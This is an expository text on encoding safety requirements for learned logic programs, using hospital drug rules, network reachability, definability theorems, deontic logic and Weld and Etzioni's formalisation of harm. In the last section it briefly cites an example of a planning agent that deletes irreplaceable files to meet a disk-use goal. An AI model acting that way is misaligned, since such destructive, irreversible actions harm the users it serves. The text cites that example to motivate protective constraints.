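
allergic(X) ↔ false

Assuming that c is allergic now produces a contradiction by itself, so the unsafe short rule passes. The proof only repeats the consistency check on the old record. To cover future patients, the designers must complete `give` but leave `ill` and `allergic` open.

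It also makes sense to treat these predicates differently. Completing give means assuming that the software orders a dose only when a rule calls for one, and engineers can build the software to do this. Completing allergic means assuming that the hospital has a record of every allergy, which programming cannot ensure. The proof for the careful rule therefore protects only patients whose allergies are on record.

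Proofs of prohibitions are also fragile. Suppose the hospital later adds the rule give(X) ← emergency(X). The completed definition becomes

give(X) ↔ (ill(X) ∧ ¬allergic(X)) ∨ emergency(X)

An allergic patient in an emergency now gets the drug, and the earlier proof no longer applies. But a proof from definite clauses that every ill child gets the drug remains valid whatever rules the hospital adds. Apt shows that this difference is unavoidable, because any method that derives negative facts from a definite program without contradicting it must be non-monotonic, meaning that new clauses can overturn its conclusions. Logic programs are easy to edit, but people have to prove every prohibition again after each edit.

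Circular definitions cause further problems. The completion of a ← not a is a ↔ ¬a, a contradiction that entails every specification, including false ones. The completion of p ← p is p ↔ p, which doesn't entail that p is false even though the program never derives p. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* states that programs without such circularity always have a consistent completion. Whether a computer can always finish the proof depends on how much of first-order logic the rules and the specification use.

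When a proof fails, the designers can add the counterexample, here an invented patient who is ill and allergic to B, to the examples and run the learner again. The learner then rejects the short rule, and if it can learn negation it may return the careful one, which passes the proof. If the language bias allows finitely many hypotheses and each rule considers one patient at a time, this process must end, because every counterexample eliminates at least one hypothesis. It may end with no acceptable rule, which would mean that no rule the language bias allows satisfies both the examples and the constraint.

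### Noise, probabilities and incomplete checks

Learners that tolerate errors weaken these guarantees in different ways. FOLD-R++ has a setting called the exception ratio. At 0.5, it stops adding main conditions to a rule once the rule covers no more than one negative example for every two positive ones, and then tries to learn exceptions for the remaining negative examples. On a dataset of census records, Wang and Gupta obtained 13 rules in about 10 seconds at 0.5, compared with hundreds of rules in about 10 minutes at zero. Shorter rule sets are easier to check, but the procedure can stop before its exceptions cover every remaining negative example, so a rule might still cover an allergic patient.

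If the learned program is probabilistic, there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether its rules satisfy s. Suppose each allergic patient independently has a 0.1% chance of getting the drug. Among 1,000 such patients, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The designers would have to specify how much risk they accept and for how many patients.

Some ways of enforcing a constraint also bring back the false conclusion about Bea. Suppose the record gives her a 30% chance of being allergic, and under the rule she gets the drug with certainty. A system could enforce s by discarding every situation that violates it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This discards every situation in which she is allergic, so the probability that she is allergic falls from 30% to zero, and she still gets the drug.

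Exact consistency checks can also require a lot of computation. The lending constraint ← lend(A, B), parent(C, A), parent(C, B) has three variables, so with 1,000 companies there are a billion combinations. Good indexing avoids checking most of them, but the learner has to repeat the check for each hypothesis it considers. In programs with complex terms such as lists, the number of combinations can be infinite. Apt shows that for some of these programs, no procedure can list everything that the closed-world assumption counts as false.

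Jorge (1998), in *Iterative Induction of Logic Programs*, reduced the work of checking constraints with a Monte Carlo method called MONIC, which generates random queries to the program and looks for one that violates a constraint. He found the method efficient but incomplete. He wanted to use constraints because a single constraint can replace many negative examples.

If one query in a thousand would reveal a violation, 1,000 independent random queries miss it about 37% of the time, and the designers need about 3,000 to bring that down to 5%. Any violation found this way is real, but finding none does not prove that the rule is safe. An incomplete check is more dangerous than an incomplete search for hypotheses, because it can let an unsafe rule pass. Random checks are useful for discarding bad hypotheses quickly during learning, but the final rule needs an exact check.

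### Checks at run time

Designers can also apply the constraint each time the program recommends a dose. When Dan arrives, the program derives give(dan), and a separate checker finds allergic(dan) in his file and blocks the dose. This works even though nobody like Dan was on record during learning, and even if the learner tolerated errors or used probabilities. The check also takes little computation because it covers only one patient. Motik and colleagues note that databases in practice similarly check constraints incrementally after each update.

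The constraint must be separate from the statements the program reasons from. Otherwise the program could again infer from a planned dose that the patient has no allergy. Motik and colleagues propose this separation for OWL, so that the system checks the constraints without using them to fill in missing data.

A run-time check of `← give(X), allergic(X)` still misses Bea if nobody has recorded her allergy. Changing the constraint to `← give(X), not cleared(X)` blocks her dose until someone has tested and cleared her, though this relies on the test result being correct and belonging to the right patient. The check can also trigger a request for the missing test, which a learner working from old records cannot do.

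Blocking an action is not always safe, though. A tax office that rejects an incomplete record can ask the person to submit it again, but a patient who urgently needs a drug may die waiting for an allergy test. A constraint without a head describes only the forbidden combination, so the designers have to specify separately what happens after the checker blocks a dose. For instance, the checker could alert a doctor who can choose another drug or override the block.

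## What first-order logic cannot define, or only at impractical length

A learner or run-time checker can apply only the requirements that someone has written down, and some are hard to encode. First-order logic may be unable to express a concept the requirement uses, so the designers need a stronger language. The concept may be impossible to define with the predicates they chose, so they need another predicate. Or the definition may exist but be too long to write, so they need helper predicates to shorten it.

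### Requirements about connections

Suppose a water company wants to guarantee that no infected machine on its network can reach a pump's controller. Its records use the predicates infected(X), controller(X) and link(X, Y), where link(X, Y) means that a cable joins X and Y. The constraint ← infected(X), controller(Y), link(X, Y) forbids a direct link. Another constraint, with one more variable, forbids a route of two links. Designers can cover any fixed number of links this way, but an infection can travel any number of links, and every formula has a finite length.

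This does not yet rule out a cleverer formula. The proof in Dawar (2010), in *Topics in Logic and Complexity*, compares two networks of the same size. One is a single ring of 4r + 6 machines, and the other is two separate rings of 2r + 3 machines each. In both networks, the machines within r links of any given machine form the same pattern, a chain of 2r + 1 machines with the given one in the middle. Hanf proved that if two networks have the same local patterns in the same numbers, and r is at least 3^p, then they satisfy the same sentences with quantifiers nested at most p deep.

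A first-order sentence with quantifiers nested three deep cannot distinguish one ring of 114 machines from two rings of 57, because the machines within r = 27 links of any given machine form the same chain in both cases. Yet only the single ring is connected. Longer rings give the same result for deeper nesting, so no first-order sentence defines connectedness.

The number 3^p comes from a game with p rounds between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator. In each round, Spoiler picks a machine in one network and Duplicator picks one in the other. Duplicator wins if the links among the chosen machines match at the end. When Spoiler picks a machine near an earlier choice, Duplicator copies the move within the matching pattern. When Spoiler picks one far from all earlier choices, Duplicator picks a machine that has the same surroundings and is also far from all earlier choices. The radius within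 which the patterns must match shrinks to a third each round.

The same argument works for the pump. The infected machine and the controller are at opposite points of the large ring in one network and in separate small rings in the other. They are 2r + 3 links apart in the large ring, so no machine has both within r links, and the local patterns still match. The infection can reach the controller only in the large ring, but no sentence of the given depth is true in one network and false in the other.

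In an image, black pixels take the place of machines, and shared edges take the place of links. A rectangular outline one pixel wide is then a ring, so "this shape is in one piece" has no first-order definition in terms of neighbouring pixels. (Such outlines always have an even number of pixels, so the example needs 116 and 58 pixels instead of 114 and 57.)

Numbering the machines does not make connectedness definable. Dawar links each machine to the one two places further on and then joins the ends, which produces one ring if the number of machines is odd and two if it is even. A first-order sentence that used the numbering to define connectedness could therefore also be used to define evenness, which Dawar lists among the computationally easy properties that first-order logic cannot define. Hanf's theorem also rules out a definition of "has no cycles", which an engineer might want for dependencies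 between machines. Bernstein and Vaduthala (2025) used the theorem in *Local and global d-rigidity are not definable in the first order logic* to show that no first-order sentence about which joints are connected by bars can define whether the framework is rigid.

Logic programs can define reachability because they allow recursion, in which a predicate appears in its own definition:

```
reach(X, Y) ← link(X, Y)
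reach(X, Y) ← link(X, Z), reach(Z, Y)
← infected(X), controller(Y), reach(X, Y)
```

Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, in *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, define "ancestor" from "parent" with the same pattern in Datalog.

This does not contradict Hanf's theorem. Read as ordinary first-order statements, the two rules for reach are also true if reach holds for every pair of machines, so they do not define reachability. A logic program adds the convention that reach holds only for pairs that the rules derive in finitely many steps. Clark's completion is too weak to express this convention because reach, like p in the rule p ← p, is defined in terms of itself. If two machines link only to each other, the completion allows reach to hold between each of them and the controller, each because the other does. A proof from the completion that neither machine reaches the controller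 would therefore fail, so the checker has to compute the reachable pairs.

The convention matters less for the pump. If an infected machine can reach the controller, the rules derive that fact and contradict the constraint, even in ordinary first-order logic. If no infected machine can reach it, no contradiction follows. But a requirement that every machine can reach a backup server depends on the convention, because the checker must conclude that a machine is cut off when the rules derive no path from it to a server.

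Other languages express connectedness directly. Second-order logic adds quantifiers over sets, so one can write that every non-empty set of machines that includes all the neighbours of its members includes every machine. Schirrmacher, Siebertz and Vigny (2023) instead add basic predicates to first-order logic. Their conn₁(X, Y, Z) means that a path from X to Y remains after someone removes Z. The company could use it to require that every route from an infected machine to the controller passes through a firewall:

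∀X∀Y (infected(X) ∧ controller(Y) → ¬conn₁(X, Y, firewall))

### Concepts that the chosen predicates cannot define

A stronger logic does not help if the record lacks the relevant facts. Suppose designers want to define permitted(X) for a hospital that permits a drug only for patients who are ill, have no allergy and have consented. The hospital's record contains only the predicates ill and allergic, so it lacks the facts about consent that the definition needs.

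nLab's *Beth definability theorem* traces a method for proving that they cannot to Alessandro Padoa in 1900. They look for two situations that satisfy the hospital's policy and agree on every available predicate, but differ in who is permitted to get the drug:

| Ann's decision, which nobody recorded | ill(ann) | allergic(ann) | permitted(ann) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She consents | true | false | true |
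| She refuses | true | false | false |

A definition of permitted in terms of ill and allergic would have to give the same answer for Ann in both situations, because the same people are ill and the same people are allergic in both. The correct answers differ, so no such definition exists.

More examples cannot teach a learner to respect consent if its vocabulary covers only illness and allergy. Suppose Ann and Bob are both ill and have no allergies, but Ann consents to the drug and Bob refuses it. The designers label give(ann) as positive and give(bob) as negative. Every general rule about illness and allergy treats the two patients alike, so an exact learner would find no general rule that fits, and one that tolerates errors might return a rule that gives Bob the drug.

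Evert Beth proved the converse in 1953. van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, states the theorem for a first-order theory T, a predicate P and a vocabulary L that does not contain P. If any two situations that satisfy T and agree on L also agree on P, then T entails an explicit definition

∀X (P(X) ↔ φ(X))

where the formula φ uses only L. A stronger version of the theorem covers theories that also mention other predicates, such as consent in the hospital's policy. Mathematicians have a familiar example in the real numbers, where addition and multiplication fix the order. The explicit definition is that x ≤ y exactly when y = x + z² for some z.

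Padoa's method and Beth's theorem together help designers see whether their predicates are sufficient. If two cases can agree on every recorded predicate but differ in whether an act is permitted, the designers need another predicate. If no such cases are possible, permission can be defined from the recorded predicates. But Beth's theorem requires a first-order theory that already settles who is permitted, and designers have to supply that theory themselves.

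The theorem also fails if only finite situations count, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Beth definability theorem* points out, and hospital records are finite. For example, suppose a patient should get a dose on the first day and then on every second day. On a finite calendar, this fixes the dose days. But no first-order formula that uses only "earlier than" defines them, because the sentence "the last day is a dose day" would then define the calendars with an odd number of days. Recursive rules can define them:

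```
dose(X) ← first(X)
dose(Z) ← dose(X), next(X, Y), next(Y, Z)
```

Many philosophers hold that moral facts supervene on ordinary facts, meaning that two situations with the same ordinary facts also have the same moral facts. Van Benthem observes that this resembles the condition in Beth's theorem. If a first-order theory captured this dependence, "permitted" could be defined in factual terms.

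Some philosophers find supervenience attractive because it seems to avoid such a reduction. They could reply that nobody has shown that a first-order theory is the right way to represent morality, and van Benthem agrees that this step needs an argument. He also notes that a definition could be too unwieldy for people to use. Designers may not be able to tell this in advance, because no general method calculates how many quantifiers the definition will need.

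### Definitions that are too long to write

Suppose a designer defines "an odd number of pixels are black" for 3-by-3 black-and-white images by listing the alternatives. Each alternative has to specify the colour of all nine pixels, because if it left one out, it would still apply when changing that pixel made the number of black pixels even. Each alternative therefore covers exactly one image. Half of the 2⁹ = 512 possible images have an odd number of black pixels, so the list has 256 alternatives.

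For n pixels, the list needs 2^(n−1) alternatives. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so the list would need 2^783 alternatives, a number with 236 digits. Ordinary safety requirements can also produce long lists. The list for "Shut down if at least 10 of the 20 smoke detectors report smoke" has 184,756 alternatives, one for each choice of ten detectors.

Helper predicates can shorten such definitions enormously. Let odd(K) mean that an odd number of pixels from the first up to K are black:

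```
odd(K) ← first(K), black(K)
odd(K) ← next(J, K), odd(J), not black(K)
odd(K) ← next(J, K), black(K), not odd(J)
```

The answer for the whole image is the value of odd at the last pixel. Three rules with variables cover images of any size, as long as B lists the pixels in order. Without variables, the designer would need one rule for the first pixel and two for each later one, or 1,567 rules for a 28 by 28 image. Cropper and Dumančić make a similar comparison for addition, where a table for n numbers has n³ entries but a logic program needs one rule. Answer set programming has expressions that count, so a single constraint is enough for the smoke detectors.

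Dantsin and colleagues describe a more general way to keep definitions short, which is to translate a circuit into rules. An "and" gate becomes one rule and a two-input "or" gate becomes two, so a circuit of m such gates needs at most 2m rules, however long the corresponding list of alternatives would be. Helper predicates save space because several later rules can use the same intermediate result.

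Not every concept has a short definition, though. There are 2^512 possible concepts over the 512 images of 3 by 3 pixels, since each image either falls under a concept or does not. A table that marks each image yes or no takes 512 bits. Fewer than 2^501 descriptions have at most 500 bits, so fewer than one concept in 2,000 has such a description, whatever language the designer uses. Concepts that people care about probably have more structure than most of these, but a designer has to know the structure to exploit it. That is easy for parity, but somebody would first have to discover the structure in the appearance of a face.

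### Expressiveness and the cost of checking

A run-time check tests whether one finite record satisfies a requirement. A computer can do this for any first-order sentence by trying all combinations of the people and things on record, although this may take a long time. Proving that rules satisfy a requirement on every possible record is harder. Full first-order logic is undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine in every case whether one statement follows from others.

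Researchers therefore restrict the language, the questions or both. Belle and Juba, in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, restrict both. Their background knowledge consists of "for all" clauses about infinitely many individuals. Arbitrary questions about such clauses are still undecidable, so they allow only questions about named individuals, such as whether Dan gets the drug. The computer then has to consider only the individuals named in the statements and a few extra ones, because everyone else behaves the same way.

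Restricted languages differ in what they leave out and in what it costs to check what follows:

| Language | A requirement it cannot state | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Full first-order logic | "The network is connected" | undecidable |
| Horn clauses with complex terms | "Ann or Bob is infected" | undecidable |
| Datalog | "Ann or Bob is infected" | polynomial in the size of the record, exponential in the size of the rules |
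| Bernays–Schönfinkel fragment | "Every dose has the approval of some doctor" | NEXPTIME-complete |

A Horn clause is either a definite clause or a constraint, and reasoning with Horn clauses is undecidable if they contain complex terms. Dantsin and colleagues report that even whether one Horn clause implies another is undecidable. Many learners therefore use a simpler test called subsumption, which checks whether substituting terms for the variables of one clause turns it into part of the other. For example, give(X) ← ill(X) subsumes give(X) ← ill(X), child(X). Subsumption is NP-complete and therefore decidable, but it misses some implications. Applying safe(next(X)) ← safe(X) twice gives safe(next(next(X))) ← safe(X), so the first clause implies the second, but it does not subsume it.

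Datalog is decidable because it excludes complex terms and requires every variable in a rule's head to appear in its body. A Datalog rule therefore cannot conclude that an ill patient has some doctor whom the record does not mention. Dantsin and colleagues report that checking whether a fact follows from a fixed set of rules is P-complete, so it takes polynomial time as the record grows. The problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, and can take exponential time, when the rules grow and the record is fixed. As with the lending constraint, each additional variable in a rule multiplies the number of combinations by the number of individuals on record.

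The restrictions exclude fewer queries than one might expect. On databases whose entries are ordered, a slight extension of Datalog expresses exactly the queries that a computer can answer in polynomial time, including connectedness and parity.

The Bernays–Schönfinkel fragment consists of sentences without complex terms in which every "there exists" comes before every "for all". According to *Separateness of Variables* (2019), Bernays and Schönfinkel proved it decidable without equality, and Ramsey extended the result to sentences with equality. "One doctor has approved every dose" is in this fragment, but "every dose has the approval of some doctor" is not. In *Expressive Power of Safe First-Order Logical Decision Trees*, Gillis and Van den Bussche (2012) give the same two sentence patterns for coloured nodes in a graph and note that neither can be rewritten in the other's form. They show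 that some ILP systems learn decision trees of which a class can express neither pattern. Trees in that class can express "every doctor has approved every dose", which needs only "for all".

A checker can still test whether rules in the fragment guarantee that every dose has some doctor's approval, because the negation, "there is a dose that no doctor has approved", has the required form. However, completing a definition can take it outside the fragment. The rule approved(X) ← approves(Y, X) is in the fragment, but its completion adds that every approved patient has some doctor who approves, and that statement does not have the required form.

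The fragment is decidable because every satisfiable sentence in it has a small model. *On the Expressive Completeness of Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey Separation Logic* (2018) states that any satisfiable sentence with n existential quantifiers has a model with at most n individuals, or one if n is zero. For the earlier proof about allergic patients, the checker therefore needs to consider only one imaginary patient. The predicates ill, allergic and give allow eight combinations for that patient, so the checker can try them all.

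Checking becomes harder quickly as the number of individuals and relations grows. Ten individuals and one three-place relation give 1,000 possible atoms and 2^1000 possible situations. *Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey with Simple Bounds is NEXPTIME-complete* (Voigt and Weidenbach, 2015) cites Lewis's 1980 proof that deciding satisfiability in the Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey fragment is NEXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can verify a proposed solution in exponential time. Searching all the situations one by one can take double-exponential time.

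Voigt and Weidenbach found that the complexity stays the same if sentences may also compare a number with a fixed bound, as in "no dose exceeds 50 milligrams". If sentences may also limit the difference between two numbers, as in "at least four hours must pass between two doses", the problem becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether the doses are always far enough apart. A run-time check, however, only has to subtract the time of the last dose from the current time before each dose.

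## Vague and contested words: harm, permission and exceptions

The allergy constraint uses two words, "give" and "allergic", that a nurse can check against a file. Its broader purpose is that the drug should harm nobody, and to write that down, designers need a predicate harms(X) and a definition for it. Everybody knew what "connected" and "an odd number of black pixels" meant, and only the logic or the length of the definition caused trouble. With "harm", the meaning itself is unclear. If a drug harms anyone in whom it causes a new symptom, then it harms a patient whose pneumonia it cures but who feels nauseous for a day. If it harms anyone who is worse off a week after the dose than before it, then it harms a dying patient whose decline it slowed, but not a patient who half recovered with it and would have recovered fully without it.

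### Definitions and typical cases

Both attempts assume what philosophers call the classical theory of concepts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, this theory implies that every complex concept has an analysis into conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses in its entry on concepts, is that a bachelor is an unmarried man:

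∀X (bachelor(X) ↔ man(X) ∧ ¬married(X))

If harm had a definition like this, designers could add it to the background knowledge B and forbid whatever met its conditions.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) counts few successes in the search for such definitions. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. For instance, someone who happens to read the correct time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief but hardly knows the time. After dozens of papers, philosophers widely agree that the old definition is wrong or incomplete, but they have not agreed on a new one. There is little reason to expect "harm" to be easier to define.

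Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that many words have no such definition. Board games, ball games and solitaire are all games, but he could find no shared feature that makes them games. They resemble each other in various overlapping ways, like relatives who have the same nose or the same walk. He called this family resemblance.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested a version of this idea in six experiments. In the first, subjects listed attributes for members of categories that people had already rated for typicality. Typicality strongly correlated with shared attributes, so the members rated most typical tended to have the most in common with the rest. The list of twenty vehicles, which Macmillan reprints, runs from car, truck and bus down to skates, wheelbarrow and elevator.

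Typicality also affects how people sort things. They are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes such effects as robust. The classical theory fails to explain these effects, but they do not refute it, because a concept can have both typical cases and a definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd" has an exact definition. The poor record of attempted definitions is stronger evidence against the classical theory than these ratings are.

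Prototype theory, the main alternative to come out of this work, holds that a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the relevant properties. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson described a consensus in their day that membership can be a matter of degree. Leech and colleagues are pessimistic about ILP. They conclude that rules may not be enough, because most human-level concepts seem to need continuous features and similarity to examples.

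Logic can partly define harm. The kind of counting constraint used for the smoke detectors could define it as any four of ten symptoms, but somebody would still have to choose the symptoms, decide whether a rash counts as much as a seizure, and defend a cut-off that separates two nearly identical patients. Similarity can also mislead. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, still call it a dog. A definition of harm based on resemblance would have to distinguish an operation from a stabbing, even though the two look much alike.

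### Cases that nobody foresaw

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a judge cannot simply deduce the answer from the rule.

Typicality does not help the judge. A wheelchair and a tank are twelfth and thirteenth on Rosch and Mervis's list, but a sensible park keeper would admit the wheelchair and stop the tank. Lon Fuller answered Hart with a case from the other end of the list, in which local people want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule was ever meant to keep it out. Even a perfect definition of "vehicle" would therefore leave the park rule wrong in some cases.

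Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had argued in 1945 that most empirical words lack a definition that covers every possible case. Waismann imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. English speakers have never decided whether such a creature would be a cat, because they have never needed to. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A hospital can make "fever" less vague by setting a temperature, but it cannot set a threshold for a situation no one has thought of.

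Medical words have open texture too. Suppose a hospital defines "allergic" as "has a positive skin test on file", and a company then develops a pill that suppresses the reaction for twelve hours. Doctors might hesitate over whether a patient who has just taken the pill is allergic, but a logic program applies the definition and immediately classifies the patient as allergic, which is safe here. It would just as quickly classify a patient with a new kind of reaction that the skin test misses as not allergic, which is unsafe.

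### A list of exceptions that does not close

Designers could avoid the word "harm" and list the circumstances in which a dose is wrong. The careful rule from the medication task has one exception:

give(X) ← ill(X), not allergic(X)

The drug may also be dangerous in pregnancy, a patient may refuse it, and a nurse on the previous shift may already have given today's dose:

```
give(X) ← ill(X), not allergic(X), not pregnant(X),
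          not refuses(X), not dosed_today(X)
```

A pharmacist would add kidney failure and a dozen interactions with other drugs. A nurse might mention that the patient cannot swallow, or that two patients named Ann have each other's wristbands. The vial may have expired or been mislabelled. Some exceptions have their own exceptions, since doctors can desensitise certain allergic patients and then give them the drug. The rule is already hard to read, and anyone who has worked on a ward could add more exceptions.

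McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, called this the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires that the oars and rowlocks be present, unbroken and compatible. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and people will still think of more. He also imagined posing the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The listener proposes walking to a bridge, since nobody said there was none. When bridges are ruled out, the listener proposes a helicopter, and on hearing the solution, objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

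Nobody has a complete list of the things that can go wrong with a dose, whereas a computer could print the alternatives for the smoke detectors, even though that list is long. Each exception also needs its own predicate and somebody to enter the facts.

### What default rules do and do not achieve

A default rule states what normally holds and leaves the exceptions to other rules. Reiter's default logic, as Wang and Gupta summarise it, allows a conclusion when a prerequisite holds and a further assumption is consistent with what one believes. Logic programmers get much the same effect with "not" and one predicate for everything abnormal:

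```
give(X) ← ill(X), not ab(X)
ab(X) ← allergic(X), not desensitised(X)
ab(X) ← pregnant(X)
```

The rule for giving the drug now stays the same no matter how many exceptions the hospital discovers, and each exception can have its own exceptions. Wang and Gupta's system can learn rules nested this way.

McCarthy's own method, circumscription, works in ordinary first-order logic with an added rule of conjecture. It assumes that a predicate holds only of the things it has to hold of, given the facts. Let A(ab) stand for the facts about ab, and let Φ be any other condition. The conjecture is

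A(Φ) ∧ ∀X (Φ(X) → ab(X)) → ∀X (ab(X) → Φ(X))

In words, if a condition at least as narrow as ab fits the same facts, then ab covers nothing beyond it. Suppose the only fact about ab is ab(bea). The condition "X is Bea" fits that fact and covers only Bea, who is abnormal, so Bea is the only abnormal patient. Ann and Bob therefore get the drug.

Circumscription is less reassuring if a laboratory has mixed up two samples and the only fact is that Ann or Bob is abnormal. It then implies that either Ann or Bob is the only abnormal patient, which rules out that both are at risk, although nobody has tested for that. McCarthy acknowledged that such conclusions are correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account, and he called circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles but a rule of conjecture in life. He did not think probabilities would remove the need for it, because people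 think of the normal case before they consider exceptions such as sea monsters, let alone estimate how likely they are.

A default shortens the rule for giving the drug but not the list of exceptions. McCarthy noted that "a tool works unless something prevents it" carries no information if read only as a claim about which tools work. Likewise, "give the drug unless something makes it wrong" is true of every drug and protects no patient until someone writes the clauses that define ab. Two defaults can also conflict. If ill patients normally get the drug and patients over eighty normally do not, the designers must say which default applies to an ill patient of eighty-five.

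For a safety requirement, the direction of the default matters more than its form. If a program gives the drug unless it can derive an exception, a patient covered by a forgotten exception will get the drug. Under the earlier constraint ← give(X), not cleared(X), that patient waits for clearance instead, though the doctor who clears patients still has to notice the swapped wristbands.

### Why "ought" needs its own logic

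Suppose Bea has received the drug in spite of her allergy and now needs adrenaline. The designers try to cover this with a rule next to the constraint:

```
← give(X), allergic(X)
adrenaline(X) ← give(X), allergic(X)
```

As with the overdue library book, B can represent the violation only as a contradiction, so once a nurse records Bea's dose, B entails every statement, including that Bea gets no adrenaline. The designers meant that Bea ought not to get the drug, which can be true even though she got it.

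"Ought" is also an awkward candidate for a predicate. In first-order logic, a predicate such as allergic applies to a thing, but "it ought to be that" applies to a whole sentence. Deontic logic therefore adds an operator O, where O p means that p is obligatory. Permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, so p is permitted when ¬O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the best-known version, standard deontic logic, in which O p is true when p holds in every acceptable situation. Two of its principles are:

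- O(p → q) → (O p → O q): if a conditional is obligatory and so is its condition, then its consequence is obligatory.
- O p → ¬O¬p: obligations do not conflict.

Deontic logic does not include "if O p, then p", so a broken obligation causes no contradiction. One could translate it into first-order logic by treating situations as objects and quantifying over the acceptable ones, but every predicate would then need an extra argument for the situation.

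This fixes the simple case. Adrenaline for Bea is harder, because it is what philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation, which says what to do once someone has broken another obligation. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed how badly such obligations fit with the rest. His example has four lines:

| Line | Statement | In standard deontic logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | O g |
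| 2 | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(g → t) |
| 3 | If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬g → O¬t |
| 4 | He does not go. | ¬g |

The English sentences could all be true together, and none of them follows from the others. In symbols, however, lines 1 and 2 yield O t by the first principle, so Jones ought to tell them. Lines 3 and 4 yield O¬t, so he ought not to. The second principle forbids having both, so the four lines contradict each other.

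Rewriting either conditional to match the other does not help. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1 alone and adds nothing. The opposite advice, O(¬g → t), would also follow from line 1. If line 2 becomes g → O t, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false condition counts as true. Dropping the principle that obligations do not conflict is worse because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, a single conflict then makes everything both obligatory and forbidden in the systems closest to the standard one.

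Most logicians concluded that conditional obligation needs its own symbol. O(q | p) means that q is obligatory given p, and on one account it is true when q holds in the best situations where p holds. This account ranks situations instead of only dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For Jones, the best situation is that he goes and tells. The next best is that he stays at home and doesn't tell, and the other two are worse. All four lines can now be true together, because the best situation overall includes his going, the best where he goes includes his telling, and the best where he stays at home includes his not telling.

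Logicians still disagree about what Jones actually ought to do. If O q follows whenever p is true and O(q | p) holds, then Jones ought not to tell. But the same inference leads to a troubling conclusion in a case by James Forrester, in which Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he is going to kill her. If Doe is going to kill her but could still refrain, the inference implies that he ought to kill her gently, although he ought not to kill her at all. Many logicians therefore allow the inference only when p is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more.

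That restriction works well for Bea because nobody can undo her dose, so the obligation to give her adrenaline takes effect. Timing does not solve every case, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* retells an example by Prakken and Sergot about a neighbourhood that ought to have no dogs. If it has no dogs, it ought to have no warning signs, but if it has dogs, it ought to have signs. Dogs and signs can be present at the same time, and nobody has to act in any particular order. Carmo and Jones separate ideal obligations from actual ones, but critics reply that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings. Thomason argues that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how the meaning of "ought" shifts with context.

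Standard deontic logic also cannot express that an act is optional but recommended. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is reasonable advice, yet its translation is a contradiction, because the logic defines what one ought to do as what one may not omit. Nurses often get instructions like this. To distinguish what a nurse must do from what would merely be better, designers need another operator or the weak constraints of answer set programming.

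### Weld and Etzioni's attempt to formalise harm

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked what it would take to build this law into software that plans its own actions. In one of their examples, a user tells a program to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

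They define two primitives, and each takes a logical sentence C that the user supplies. The first, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make C false at any point. If W₀ is the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ the description after the j-th action, then for every way θ of replacing the variables in C with particular things and for every j:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

To protect the files, a user could write

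dont-disturb(written_to_tape(F) ∨ isa(F, file))

so that every file stays either on tape or on the disk. When the planner considers deleting paper.tex, it finds that this would violate the constraint unless the file is on tape. It then has four options. It can go ahead if the effect already held at the start, but paper.tex still exists. It can prevent the effect if the effect depends on some condition, but deletion always deletes. It can copy the file to tape first, or it can refuse to delete it. The check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects of the action multiplied by the size of the constraint.

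The second primitive, restore(C), lets the agent make C false temporarily if it makes C true again by the end. An agent with restore(compressed(F)) may unpack old mail files to search them but has to compress them again. A user's order overrides restore but never dont-disturb, so the agent obeys an order to leave the mail files uncompressed but refuses to destroy a file that dont-disturb protects.

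Dont-disturb constraints are measured from the initial state, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. They therefore never contradict each other, which is useful because no algorithm can detect every contradiction among ordinary constraints. But measuring from the initial state also weakens the protection of anyone who is already badly off. If Bea is in pain at the start, dont-disturb(¬pain(X)) places no limit on how much more pain the agent causes her, because ¬pain(Bea) was already false. To limit this, the user would need a predicate for each level of pain.

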